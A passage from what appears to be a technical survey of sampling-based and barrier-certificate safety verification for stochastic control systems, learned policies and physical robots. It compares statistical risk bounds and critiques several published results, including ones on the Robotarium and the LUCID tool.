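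Wu and colleagues emphasise systems 1 and 4, where the sampled check passed although the search for a proof failed. The search correctly failed on system 1, which has no strict certificate because some disturbances push it out of its safe set, a disc of radius 0.8. According to the system's equations, this requires a disturbance about four standard deviations below the mean, even at the most vulnerable point on the edge of the disc. Such a disturbance occurs about twice in 100,000 steps. Wu and colleagues simulated 1,000 successors from each of a million random states and saw none leave the disc. The two results are consistent because the proof search tests whether the system can ever leave the disc, while the sampled check tests whether it usually stays inside.

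By contrast, ordinary disturbances take System 6, a model of interacting species, out of the safe set within a few steps. Neither method certifies it, which is the correct result.

For systems that sometimes fail, Wu and colleagues also compared certificates that give each state its own lower bound on the chance of a safe next step. On system 1, the sampled bound was about 0.99 everywhere, much tighter than the bound from the model's equations. On system 6, the model-based bound quickly fell to zero near the edge of the safe set, while the sampled bound stayed informative.

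They attribute this mainly to the template. The model-based certificate is a single polynomial that has to stay low inside the safe set and be at least 1 everywhere outside it. The sampled certificate is a polynomial inside the set and exactly 1 outside, so it can jump at the edge. This piecewise function does not fit easily into a sum-of-squares program, because its expected value at the next state is usually not a polynomial, but a sampled average is easy to compute for any function. Sampling can therefore give a better bound even when the equations are known.

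However, the tighter bound holds for at least 95% of states rather than all of them, and only for the next step. The model-based function also bounds the risk over a longer horizon, by the c-martingale theorem.

Drawing several successors from each state can also use transitions less efficiently than drawing one successor from each of more states. With 1,000 states from system 1 and one successor each, Wu and colleagues could show that 80% of states have at least an 80% chance of a safe successor. Repeated draws from each state raised that chance to 96%, but required at least 10,000 transitions. By their formula, 10,000 separate states with one successor each would raise it to 98%. Repeated draws therefore help when new starting states are scarce, but not when the main limit is the number of transitions.

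The reported times do not reflect this burden because simulating a short formula takes almost no time. On system 8, the sampled certificate with state-by-state bounds took 9.2 seconds, compared with 153.4 seconds for the model-based one. On system 6, it took 20.4 seconds, compared with 10.3 seconds. It used 631 successors from each of 27,164 states on system 6, or about 17 million transitions. Collecting that many transitions on physical equipment at one per second would take 198 days, not counting the time needed to return the equipment to each starting state.

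## Trials on learned policies and physical robots

Nearly all the systems in those comparisons were described by short formulas that a computer can simulate millions of times. Researchers have also tried sampling methods on trained neural networks and physical robots, where runs are slower and the equations are often unavailable. Controllers in this work are usually called policies, and many come from reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to collect a reward.

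### Neural policies in simulated tasks

Gros and colleagues proposed deep statistical model checking, which applies failure counting to a trained network. As *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes it, the method starts from a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probabilities of the next state for every state and action but leaves the choice of action open. At each choice, the simulator passes the state to the network and takes the action it returns. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021) calls the network a black-box oracle. Because the network settles every choice, only random events remain, and the binomial bounds apply. Sampling many strategies could not give an upper bound on the risk of the worst one, but this method only has to evaluate one strategy, the trained network.

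The test case was a simplified version of Racetrack, a driving task in which a car must reach a goal in as few steps as possible without hitting a wall. The method can treat the network as a black box, but it needs an executable formal model of the task. If that model is small enough, a verifier could list every reachable state and calculate the crash probability exactly, so sampling is useful when there are too many states to list.

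In *PAS*, Singh and Easwaran (2024) require only a simulator that reports a cost at each step. They tested policies on three tasks. In the first, an agent must reach a goal without crossing an ellipse. In mountain car, a car must climb a hill without backing past a certain point. In CartPole, a cart must balance a pole without moving too far to either side. For each task, they compared a well-trained policy with one whose training they had stopped early, using 10,000 runs and a confidence of 0.99999. The last column below gives the approximate number of failed runs that their formula implies.

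| Task | Training steps | Guaranteed safe share of runs | Failed runs in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 500,000 | 99.7% | 4 |
| Navigation | 100,000 | 33.3% | 6,300 |
| Mountain car | 5 million | 82.4% | 1,560 |
| Mountain car | 1 million | 30.3% | 6,600 |
| CartPole | 1 million | 98.4% | 100 |
| CartPole | 300,000 | 14.1% | 8,100 |

A run counts as safe if its total cost is at most 20. Each step in the unsafe region adds 10 to the cost in the first two tasks and 5 in CartPole, with later steps discounted. A run can therefore count as safe even if it spends two steps in the unsafe region, or four in CartPole. The guarantee does not bound the probability that a run enters that region.

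Singh and Easwaran also fit a barrier, a linear function of the state, to the runs that remain after they remove the failures. The region where this function is non-negative is meant to contain the policy's behaviour, but it overlaps the unsafe set in all three tasks, even for the well-trained policies. The function is therefore not a barrier certificate in Prajna and Jadbabaie's sense. One reason for the overlap is that the remaining runs can include a few unsafe steps. Another is that the function is linear, so its non-negative region has a flat boundary. If that region contains the start and the goal, it also contains the straight line between them, and must overlap any unsafe ellipse lying across that line.

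The barrier also plays no part in the risk bound. With L = ln(1/β), N runs and k failures, the formula is

ε = (k + L + √(L² + 2kL))/N,

which matches Campi and Garatti's discarding bound for a single variable. For four failures in 10,000 runs it gives 0.31%. The exact binomial bound is 0.21%, so the formula is valid, if slightly loose, as a bound on the probability that a new run costs more than 20. For a fitted region with five coefficients, as in the navigation task, the full discarding theorem would give 0.33%, and it would also require a convex problem. The safety figures in the table are sound because they come from counting.

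In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) use such barriers to improve a policy. They fit a cautious region and a more generous one, then train the policy further on states between the two. The barriers are functions of features that a second network extracts from images. On Ant, a simulated four-legged walker, the two risk bounds fell from 0.11 and 0.41 to 0.09 and 0.18; with ordinary training they were 0.20 and 0.45. On CartPole, they fell from 0.21 and 0.48 to 0.10 and 0.15; with ordinary training they were 0.21 and 0.43.

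The comparison suggests that the extra training helps, but the bounds are doubtful. As printed, the formula gives a risk of exactly zero when a barrier has one coefficient and no run fails, however small the number of runs N. A valid bound would be at least about ln(1/β)/N. The size of the error depends on N, which the extended abstract does not give.

*ROVER* (2025) checks a policy trained to drive one track of the video game *Mario Kart* against rules written in temporal logic. All 100 runs used the same track and starting conditions, so they differed only because the policy chooses its actions partly at random. If all 100 runs obeyed a rule, the chance of the policy breaking it in a run would be at most 4.5% at 99% confidence, but only for that track and those starting conditions.

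### A candidate barrier on physical robots

The Robotarium is a laboratory where outside researchers can run their own programs on a group of small wheeled robots over the internet. *Safe, Remote-Access Swarm Robotics Research on the Robotarium* (Pickem, Wang and colleagues, 2016) describes its built-in safety routines, which are meant to prevent collisions without overly restricting which programs users can run. The routines are based on barrier certificates and interfere with a user's program as little as possible.

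Akella and Ames (2022), in *A Barrier-Based Scenario Approach to Verify Safety-Critical Systems*, tested whether these routines keep the robots apart. Their candidate barrier h is the smallest distance between any two robots minus the required distance, so h is negative when two robots are too close. They drew random starting positions and goals for three robots, ran the system for 100 steps, and found the largest γ for which

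h(next state) ≥ γ·|h(current state)|

held at every recorded step. This is a scenario program with one variable, and its solution γ* is the smallest ratio of the next h to the size of the current one. If γ* is at least zero, the robots kept their distance in every run. If it is negative, at least one run broke the rule, and the data contain the counterexample. The sign of γ* therefore gives the same verdict as checking the runs directly, while its size shows how quickly the safety margin shrank in the worst step.

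In the simulator, 100 runs gave γ* = 0.953, so every run was safe. On the physical robots, 100 runs gave γ* = −3.057, because the robots came too close in one run. Akella and Ames also tested a four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, which had to stay at least 0.35 metres from four obstacles. It did so in all 50 runs, with γ* = 0.393.

The reported upper bounds on the risk are 0.14% for the simulator and 0.19% for the four-legged robot, at a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁶. These bounds assume that every step is an independent sample, so 100 runs of 100 steps count as 10,000 samples. But, as with the cart, the steps within a run are not independent. Counting each run as one sample gives much weaker bounds.

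| System | Runs | Unsafe runs | Published risk bound | Bound from counting runs, same confidence | Bound from counting runs, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotarium simulator | 100 | 0 | 0.14% | 12.9% | 4.5% |
| Robotarium hardware | 100 | 1 | none for safety | 15.4% | 6.5% |
| Four-legged robot | 50 | 0 | 0.19% | 24.1% | 8.8% |

The published bounds have a second problem. Even if the steps were independent, the bound would apply to a random step, but the claim is about a whole run. If one run in ten contained a single bad step out of 100, only one step in 1,000 would be bad. When Akella and Ames doubled the length of the runs to 200 steps in a further experiment with four robots, the claimed risk per run fell from 0.14% to 0.07% without any extra runs, even though a longer run has more opportunities to fail.

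The claim about the simulator still appears to be true. Akella and Ames simulated 50,000 further runs and estimated the risk at about zero. If none of those runs failed, they support a bound of 0.03% at the same confidence. Collecting as many runs on the four-legged robot would be harder. Its 50 runs took 12.5 minutes of recorded motion. Establishing a risk of 0.19% at the stated confidence would take about 7,270 runs without a failure, or 30 hours of motion, plus the time to reset the robot and the obstacles.

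In 400 further runs on the Robotarium hardware, no step had a ratio below −3.057, which Akella and Ames count as support for their bound. But a ratio of −3.057 means that the robots broke the distance rule by about three times the margin they had one step earlier. A less severe violation would pass this check, so it does not show that the 400 runs were safe. The one unsafe run among the first 100 is more informative because it shows that the physical system can break a rule that the simulated one kept, although the test does not identify the cause.

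### Value at risk as a one-variable program

Scoring each run with a single number avoids the problem of dependent steps. Akella, Ahmadi and Ames (2022), in *A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification*, give each run a robustness score, which is negative if the run fails and otherwise measures the margin by which it passed. They bound the score's value at risk, a measure banks use for possible losses. For a loss X, the value at risk at level ε is the smallest number ζ such that X is at most ζ with probability at least 1 − ε. For the cart, the 1% value at risk of the peak offset is the level that only 1% of runs exceed.

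The verifier bounds the value at risk from above by finding the smallest ζ that is at least as large as every sampled loss, which is the largest sampled loss. This is the same one-variable scenario program as for the cart's highest peak, so the bound holds with probability at least 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ. If the loss is the negative of the robustness score, at most a fraction ε of new runs will score below the worst observed run, with the same confidence.

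Akella and colleagues applied the method to three simulated Robotarium robots, which had 30 seconds to reach their goals while staying at least 0.15 metres apart. (The printed formula for the score swaps the minimum and maximum over time, but the requirement is clear from the text.) For ε = 0.0275 and a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁶, they needed 496 runs and used 500. The lowest score was 0.0103, just above zero, so at most 2.75% of new runs should fail. In 20,000 further runs, 0.13% scored below 0.0103.

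The researchers repeated the procedure 50 times. That is too few to test a confidence of one in a million, but the results were close to what the theory predicts. In the worst repetition, 1.14% of new runs scored below the bound, compared with a predicted figure of about 0.9% for the worst of 50. With six robots instead of three, 500 runs were again enough, and the worst figure was 1.46%. In one of the three-robot repetitions, the lowest score was −2.26. The distance rule cannot produce a score below −0.15, so the robots must have missed their goals in that run. The resulting bound was still valid, but it was too low to certify the system.

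Using the largest loss as the estimate wastes information when the sample is large. In a test with 5,000 draws from a standard normal distribution, this estimate exceeded the true 1% value at risk by at least 0.78 in all 30 trials. Discarding the 33 largest draws would typically reduce the excess to about 0.14 and still give 99% confidence.

Value at risk also doesn't measure how bad the worst runs are. If 1% of runs end in a collision, the value at risk at 2.75% is the same whether the robots touch gently or destroy each other. Conditional value at risk, the average loss over the worst fraction ε of runs, distinguishes these cases. According to the survey *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024), more verification work uses measures of this kind than value at risk. However, a finite sample can bound an average only if the verifier can put an upper limit on the loss.

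The method also works for properties other than the robot's motion. Some controllers solve an optimisation problem at every step, and they can fail because the problem has no solution or takes too long to solve. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Nonlinear Safety-Critical Optimal Control* (Ames, 2023) uses sampling to bound the probability that the problem has no solution, and to bound the controller's longest running time on its actual hardware. A barrier certificate for the equations of motion would normally depend on the assumption that a solution exists and is found in time.

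### When every run needs a person

Robots that handle objects often learn by behaviour cloning, in which a network imitates demonstrations by a human operator. This training doesn't need a simulator, so the tester is left without one and has to run trials on the physical robot. Someone has to put the objects back after each run. Showing with 99% confidence that the risk of failure is at most 1% takes 459 runs without a failure, or about 38 hours if each run and reset together take five minutes.

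Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, note that robotics researchers commonly report a success rate from fewer than 50 runs. If 45 of 50 runs succeed, the reported rate is 90%, but the Clopper–Pearson bound shows only that the true rate is at least 80%, at 95% confidence.

To estimate the success rate more closely from few runs, Vincent and colleagues use a tighter bound than Clopper–Pearson. Because the number of successes is a whole number, the Clopper–Pearson bound usually has a higher confidence than the tester asked for. The tighter bound adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count, which makes the confidence exact. This bound is well established in statistics but rarely used, and it has the smallest average underestimate of the success rate of any bound with the same confidence. Vincent and colleagues add a practical way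 to calculate the maximum average underestimate, so a tester can choose the number of runs in advance.

Because of the random number, two laboratories with identical results could publish different bounds. If all 20 of 20 runs succeed, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the success rate is 86.1% at 95% confidence. The randomised bound is 89.1% if the random number is 0.5, and 100% if it is above 0.95, so one in twenty laboratories with this result would claim that the controller always succeeds. The randomised bound has the stated confidence over many tests, but the slightly weaker Clopper–Pearson bound is easier to defend in a safety case.

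Some tasks have a graded score instead of success or failure. For these, Vincent and colleagues bound the whole distribution of scores at once, so the tester can choose a threshold after seeing the data. The standard tool is the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. With 50 runs at 95% confidence, it limits the true share of runs below any threshold to the observed share plus 17 percentage points. They use a tighter version, but a bound that covers every threshold is still looser than a bound for one threshold fixed in advance. If none of the 50 runs scored below that fixed threshold, the limit would be 5.8%.

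They recommend writing down the number of runs and the rule for choosing starting conditions before the test, so that early results can't influence either. They also warn against testing into the evening, because the runs no longer share one distribution when the light changes.

Researchers often want to know only which of two policies is better, but even that can take many runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 80% and 90%, a fixed-size test with a 5% error rate needs about 160 runs of each policy, or 26 hours in total at five minutes a run. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) presents a sequential comparison designed to stop nearly as early as possible. Vincent and colleagues argue that a comparison alone is not enough, because common tests measure the difference by an odds ratio, which is about the same for success rates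 of 1% and 2% as for 98% and 99%. They therefore bound each policy's success rate separately.

The same statistics apply to vision-language-action models, which take a written or spoken instruction as well as camera images. Each sample then includes an instruction, and a bound holds only for the mix of instructions, objects and scenes that the testers sampled from. For all these policies, "failure" usually means not completing the task, so a tester concerned about injuries has to define and count those separately.

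### Which policies a barrier proof could cover

Mountain car and CartPole have published equations with two and four state variables respectively, and the networks that control them are usually small, so a counterexample loop or bound propagation could attempt a proof for either. No proof could show that every run of the mountain car policy is safe, because about one run in six exceeded even the lenient cost limit. The same is true of the well-trained CartPole policy, which failed in about 1% of runs. A stochastic certificate could still give an upper bound on each policy's probability of failure. Racetrack has a formal model by design, so a verifier could look for a certificate there too.

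The simulated Robotarium has known equations of motion, and its safety routine enforces a barrier condition. A safety proof is therefore possible for the model, provided the routine can always find a command that satisfies the condition. Such a proof covers the physical robots only as far as they behave like the model, as the unsafe run on the hardware illustrates.

Walking robots are harder because their feet repeatedly make and break contact with the ground. Each combination of feet on the ground has its own equations, so a four-legged robot has 16 modes, and the velocities can jump when a foot lands. Barrier certificates for hybrid systems allow such switches, but the verifier has to know the friction and stiffness of each contact. In the test of the Unitree A1, Akella and Ames recorded only the robot's position on the floor. That was enough to check the distance to the obstacles in each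 run, but the robot's next position also depends on its speed and the state of its legs, so a proof would need a model of these as well.

A robot hand has the same difficulty with contact, and the objects it handles add their own positions, shapes and weights to the state. Vincent and colleagues rule out formal methods for their policies because they assume neither a model of the environment nor any particular structure in the policy. When the network chooses actions from camera images, a proof also needs a function that computes the image from the state of the room, accounting for lighting, shadows and reflections. A simulator's rendering program is such a function, although it may be too complex to analyse, and nobody has an exact one for a real camera.

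## When conditions of use differ from conditions of testing

The Robotarium's safety routine kept the robots apart in all 100 simulated runs but not in all 100 physical ones. Even a flawless bound from the simulator could not have ruled out this failure, because it covers only new runs from the same distribution as the simulated ones. A barrier proof is similarly limited to the equations it starts from. Engineers can often repair a guarantee whose assumptions fail if they can quantify how far off those assumptions are.

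### A different mix of runs

Failure counting, scenario bounds and conformal prediction all assume that runs in use follow the test distribution. The simplest correction for a difference uses the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. If a tester has bounded the risk at 0.001 and the distance is at most 0.05, the risk in use is at most 0.051. If the tester knows that no event is more than ten times as likely in use as in the test, the risk in use is at most 0.01. Neither correction gives a useful bound when an operator always starts the cart at 0.2 after a test that drew starts uniformly, because that exact start had probability zero in the test.

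The distance also depends on what the verifier compares. Suppose the cart's jolts are 10% stronger in use. The total variation distance between whole trajectories is about 0.5, because the difference accumulates over a hundred jolts, while the distance between the peaks of the runs is only about 0.2. The probability of a peak above 1 rises from about 0.001 to about 0.004, so both distances give valid but very loose bounds. The bounds are loose because they cover the worst case, in which the whole difference consists of extra failures.

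Robust conformal prediction accounts for differences between testing and use during calibration. Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024), in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, use it to predict where a real system will go from simulated runs. They train a neural network to imitate the simulator, compute the states the network can reach, and enlarge that set to cover the network's errors. They choose the size of the enlargement by calibrating at a stricter miss rate than the one they want in reality. If the target miss rate is α and the total variation distance between the distributions of simulated and real runs is τ, they calibrate at α − τ. A target of 5% with τ = 0.04 therefore requires calibration at 1%, which takes at least 99 runs. With τ = 0.05, the calibration rate would be 0%, and no number of runs is enough.

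They also give each run a single score, its largest weighted error, whereas an earlier method calibrated every state variable separately at every step. With four variables and 50 steps, that method would split a 5% target into 200 shares of 0.025%, and a shift of only 0.00025 would use up each share.

*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) applies the repair while a system is running. Its method predicts the rest of the run and allows for both prediction error and shift when judging whether the run will satisfy a temporal-logic formula. It assumes nothing about the predictor and needs only an upper limit on the shift. The experiments used a simulated Franka robot arm. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) extends the approach to requirements about space as well as time.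 Its score is the predicted safety margin minus the true one, so subtracting a high quantile of the score from a new prediction gives a lower bound on the true margin.

Scenario bounds have a repair based on how far runs move. The Wasserstein distance μ between two distributions is the smallest average distance by which one would have to move runs from the first to turn it into the second. Pantazis and Chong (2026), in *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*, fit a set to each time step and require it to contain every recorded trajectory even after any perturbation of size up to R. They can let some trajectories violate this requirement, at a penalty. If the resulting bound is ε, the risk in use is at most

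ε + μ/R.

The second term follows from Markov's inequality. If runs move by μ on average, at most a fraction μ/R of them move by more than R. The perturbation margin covers those that move by R or less.

Pantazis and Chong tested this on a system with two state variables and a horizon of 25 steps. In each of five experiments, they fitted sets to 1,000 trajectories, then tested the sets on 3,000 trajectories with slightly different average starts and disturbances, and with about 5% more spread. The observed share of trajectories that left the sets was always below the bound. However, μ was 0.0243, so with the perturbation radius of 0.03 from their first experiment, the second term alone would be 0.81, which would make the test easy to pass.

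A larger R reduces the second term but enlarges the sets and may also raise ε. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025), which supplies the underlying theory, recommends plotting the risk bound against perturbation strength to find any level at which the bound jumps.

All of these repairs require a limit on the shift, which is hard to justify without data from the conditions of use. A verifier who can collect such data may not need the repair. At 99% confidence, 88 clean runs under the new conditions bound the risk at 0.051, the same figure as the total variation argument. The repairs are most useful when the limit comes from elsewhere, such as a manufacturer's tolerance on the strength of a motor.

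### One long log

The same methods also require independent samples, or at least exchangeable ones. Calafiore's results do not cover dependent time series, although he considers them important for control. Treating each whole trajectory as one sample avoids the problem within a run, because the steps of a run may then depend on each other in any way. But a machine that operates without resets produces only one trajectory, so its log provides only one sample, however long it is.

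For estimating the cart's average offset, 19 successive states give about as much information as one independent state. Rare failures need a different calculation. The verifier can cut a log of 100,000 steps into blocks of 100 and discard every second block. The remaining 500 blocks are nearly independent because the cart "mixes", meaning that its present offset becomes less useful for predicting later offsets as the gap between them grows. The correlation between offsets 100 steps apart is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003.

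The blocks are still slightly dependent, so the verifier has to subtract the error from treating them as independent from β. For the cart, treating 500 such blocks as independent changes the probability of any event by at most about 0.004. At 99% confidence overall, β is 0.01, which leaves 0.006 for the zero-failure bound. If none of the 500 blocks contains a failure, the risk is then bounded at about 1.0%. A thousand independent runs with the same total number of steps would give a bound of 0.46%.

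This bound applies to blocks that start where the cart usually is, not to runs that start from an unusual state. The verifier also has to know how fast the system mixes, which for the cart follows from the factor 0.9 but may not be clear from a log. If the floor is wet for one month each year, a log from a dry month contains no information about wet conditions, even if the offsets seem to settle quickly.

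### From simulator to hardware

A simulator can supply millions of independent runs, but the simulated system differs from the real one. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, measure this difference directly. They put the hardware in a randomly drawn state, apply a random command, and compare the result with the model's prediction from the same state and command. The largest difference over N comparisons, Λ, is the solution of a one-variable scenario program. If N is 459, we can be 99% confident that the difference in a new comparison will exceed Λ with probability at most 1%.

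The controller is then tested in a more difficult simulation, which adds a random disturbance of size up to Λ to every step. The four-legged robot is modeled as a unicycle updated ten times a second, while its own control loop runs a thousand times a second. Controllers tuned this way worked on the robot and on the Robotarium without further adjustment.

The bound applies to a single step, but a ten-second run of the robot has 100 steps. Adding up 1% per step gives 100%, which is no guarantee for the run. Limiting the total to 1% would take about 46,000 comparisons, or 77 minutes of motion plus resets. Even then, the guarantee would hold only if the states that the controller visits resemble those drawn for the comparisons.

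Drawing the disturbance at random is a more serious problem. Suppose the model is the cart without jolts, but the real floor slopes and pushes the cart 0.21 to the right at every step. Every comparison gives a difference of 0.21, so Λ is exactly right. In the simulator, disturbances drawn uniformly between −0.21 and 0.21 mostly cancel out, and fewer than one run in a hundred million reaches the unsafe set. On the real floor the pushes accumulate, and every run is unsafe by step 30. The set of disturbances contains the true one, but random draws almost never produce it a hundred times in a row. The verifier therefore has to check the worst sequence of disturbances rather than random ones.

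Comparing whole runs avoids this problem. *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) bounds a robot's performance in simulation and identifies the gap to hardware. The verifier can subtract this gap from the simulated safety margin, and by Calafiore's rule for combining bounds, the two risks add up. With 4,603 simulated runs and 459 runs paired between simulation and hardware, the real margin falls below the reduced one in at most 1.1% of runs, at 98% confidence. But if the 459 hardware runs were all safe, they would be enough to bound the risk of an unsafe run at 1%, at 99% confidence, without any simulator. One-step comparisons are more useful because they describe the machine rather than one controller, so a designer can reuse them for the next controller.

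A single value of Λ also has to cover the states where the model is least accurate. *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* (2024) replaces it with a function of the state and the input, so a controller needs a large margin only where the model is inaccurate. That function measures the gap between a mathematical model and a detailed simulator, so the result applies to a real machine only if the simulator is accurate.

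### Errors in the equations

A barrier certificate can allow for the worst error at every step. Suppose the true next state is always within δ of the model's prediction f(x), and B changes by at most L per unit of distance. The true value of B is then at most Lδ higher than the predicted one. The proof still works if the verifier replaces the condition on the dynamics with a stricter one:

B(f(x)) ≤ −Lδ wherever B(x) ≤ 0.

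L is known because the verifier chose B. For the noise-free cart with B(x) = |x| − 1.9, L is 1 and the value of B at the model's next state is at most −0.19, so the proof holds for any error up to 0.19. The proof correctly fails for the sloping floor.

For a noisy system, the same reasoning raises the allowed increase c by Lδ and the failure bound by LδT. With B(x) = x²/4 and an error of 0.001, the cart's bound over 100 steps would rise from 0.26 to about 0.36. Checking the worst error at each state separately gives a bound of only 0.2601, because an error raises B most where B is steep, far from the line, and there B is already falling on average.

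An error in the noise distribution can have a much larger effect. The best certificate found earlier for the cart, exp(8.5(x² − 4)), gave a bound of 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁴. If the jolts are 10% stronger than the verifier assumed, this function rises by more than 1 per step on average near the unsafe set and gives no bound. Changing 8.5 to 7 makes it valid again, with a bound of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ for the stronger jolts. The verifier should therefore choose the certificate for the strongest plausible noise, even though a steeper function gives a smaller bound under the assumed noise.

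In each case, the verifier needs a value for the error, and Samari and colleagues point out that this is hard to obtain for an identified model. A bound from random comparisons, such as Λ, is not enough, because it allows exceptions and the proof needs a limit that holds at every state.

### Lipschitz constants estimated from data

The same difficulty arises with the Lipschitz constant of the unknown dynamics when a certificate is fitted to sampled states. The obvious estimate is the largest slope between any two sampled states. Without noise, this can never exceed the true constant, so any error is an underestimate, which could lead to certifying an unsafe system. The estimate may be very close if the system is smooth, but one cannot tell from the data whether it is smooth between the samples.

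Noise has the opposite effect and makes the estimate too high. With 2,100 states spread over the cart's range, neighbours are about 0.0024 apart, but jolts of 0.1 can make x² differ by several tenths between their successors. The largest slopes are then in the hundreds, although the true constant is 0.95. An estimate that high would require an impractical number of samples.

If the verifier draws pairs of states at random and takes the largest slope as its estimate, a scenario argument can bound, with a stated confidence, the share of pairs with a steeper slope, but the proof needs a constant that holds for every pair. The steeper pairs could include the whole faulty band between 0.199 and 0.2, which is the kind of fault the constant was meant to exclude.

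A limit from physics, such as the greatest force a motor can exert, is safer, but it is usually larger than the true constant and so requires more samples. Doubling the constant halves the permitted gap between samples, which multiplies the number of samples by about 2ⁿ for n state variables, a factor of 16 for four variables.

### LUCID

*LUCID* (Casablanca, Schön and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that builds a stochastic barrier certificate from recorded transitions without a Lipschitz constant. For any smooth function B, the tool estimates the expected value of B at the next state as a weighted sum of B's values at the recorded successor states. Transitions that started near the current state get most of the weight. This estimator, called a conditional mean embedding, replaces the equations of motion.

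The tool builds B from a small number of sine and cosine waves, so the barrier conditions are linear in the coefficients. It imposes these conditions on a grid of states, with a margin to cover the states in between. The tool can compute this margin because a sum of waves with a known highest frequency can change only by a limited amount between grid points. A linear program then minimises γ + cT, the usual bound on the probability of failure.

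To allow for errors in the estimate, the tool can consider every distribution within a chosen radius of it. In the extended version of *LUCID* (2025), the program reduces the permitted increase in B at each step by the product of the radius, a limit on the size of B's coefficients, and a constant of the estimator. Over T steps, the failure bound therefore rises by up to T times that product.

Casablanca and colleagues tested the tool with 1,000 transitions per system.

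| System | State variables | Steps | Certified probability of safety | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 15 | 93.07% | 1 s |
| Barr₂, nonlinear | 2 | 5 | 63.17% | 4 min 38 s |
| Barr₃, nonlinear | 2 | 5 | 51.63% | 3 min 20 s |
| Overtaking car with a neural controller | 3 | 5 | 53.66% | 93 min 56 s |

Simulations from selected starting states were safe about 95–100% of the time, so the certified safety probabilities are conservative. The linear system halves its state at each step and adds a random disturbance with standard deviation 0.1. Its true failure probability is below 10⁻¹⁰ even from the worst starting state, compared with the certified upper limit of 7%.

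The figures are also not yet guarantees about the real systems. Casablanca and colleagues state that these benchmarks certify safety only with respect to the distribution estimated from the data, which leaves out the allowance for estimation error. In the linear example, with the published limit of 2 on the coefficients, each 0.001 of radius would add up to 0.03 to the failure bound, so a radius of 0.031 could reduce the certified 93% to zero. Even if all 1,000 transitions had started from the same state, the typical error could be as large as 1/√1,000, or about 0.03. A lower limit on the coefficients would reduce this loss but also restrict the choice of B. For the linear system, the tool can use dReal to check the certificate against the true equation, but a verifier with a black box has no equation to check against.

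The results also depend on tuning. In the extended version, ten settings for the linear system gave certified probabilities from 74.87% to 93.07%, and 21 settings for Barr₂ gave 44.69% to 63.17%. Some settings control how strongly the estimator smooths the data. Choosing the highest figure without allowing for error may favour an overly optimistic estimate.

LUCID assumes that the verifier can observe the full state and that the transitions are independent, with starting states drawn uniformly from the whole state space. For dependent data, Casablanca and colleagues cite work that discards an initial period or counts fewer effective samples, depending on how fast the system mixes. LUCID's estimator assumes smoothness, which serves the same purpose as a Lipschitz constant, so the tool can miss the same faults. A thousand uniform samples between −2.5 and 2.5 miss the cart's faulty band 82%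 of the time, and the estimator then infers the behaviour there from nearby samples that show no fault.

Casablanca and colleagues reject Monte Carlo simulation because it gives guarantees only for fixed initial states. A tester can also draw the initial states at random, but the resulting bound depends on the distribution they were drawn from. A barrier certificate that is valid at every state gives a bound that does not depend on that distribution. Sampling cannot give such a bound without further assumptions, because all the failures could come from initial states too rare to appear in the test. If the cart's operator later starts every run at 0.2, a tester who relied on uniformly drawn initial states has to test again, but the barrier proof still applies.
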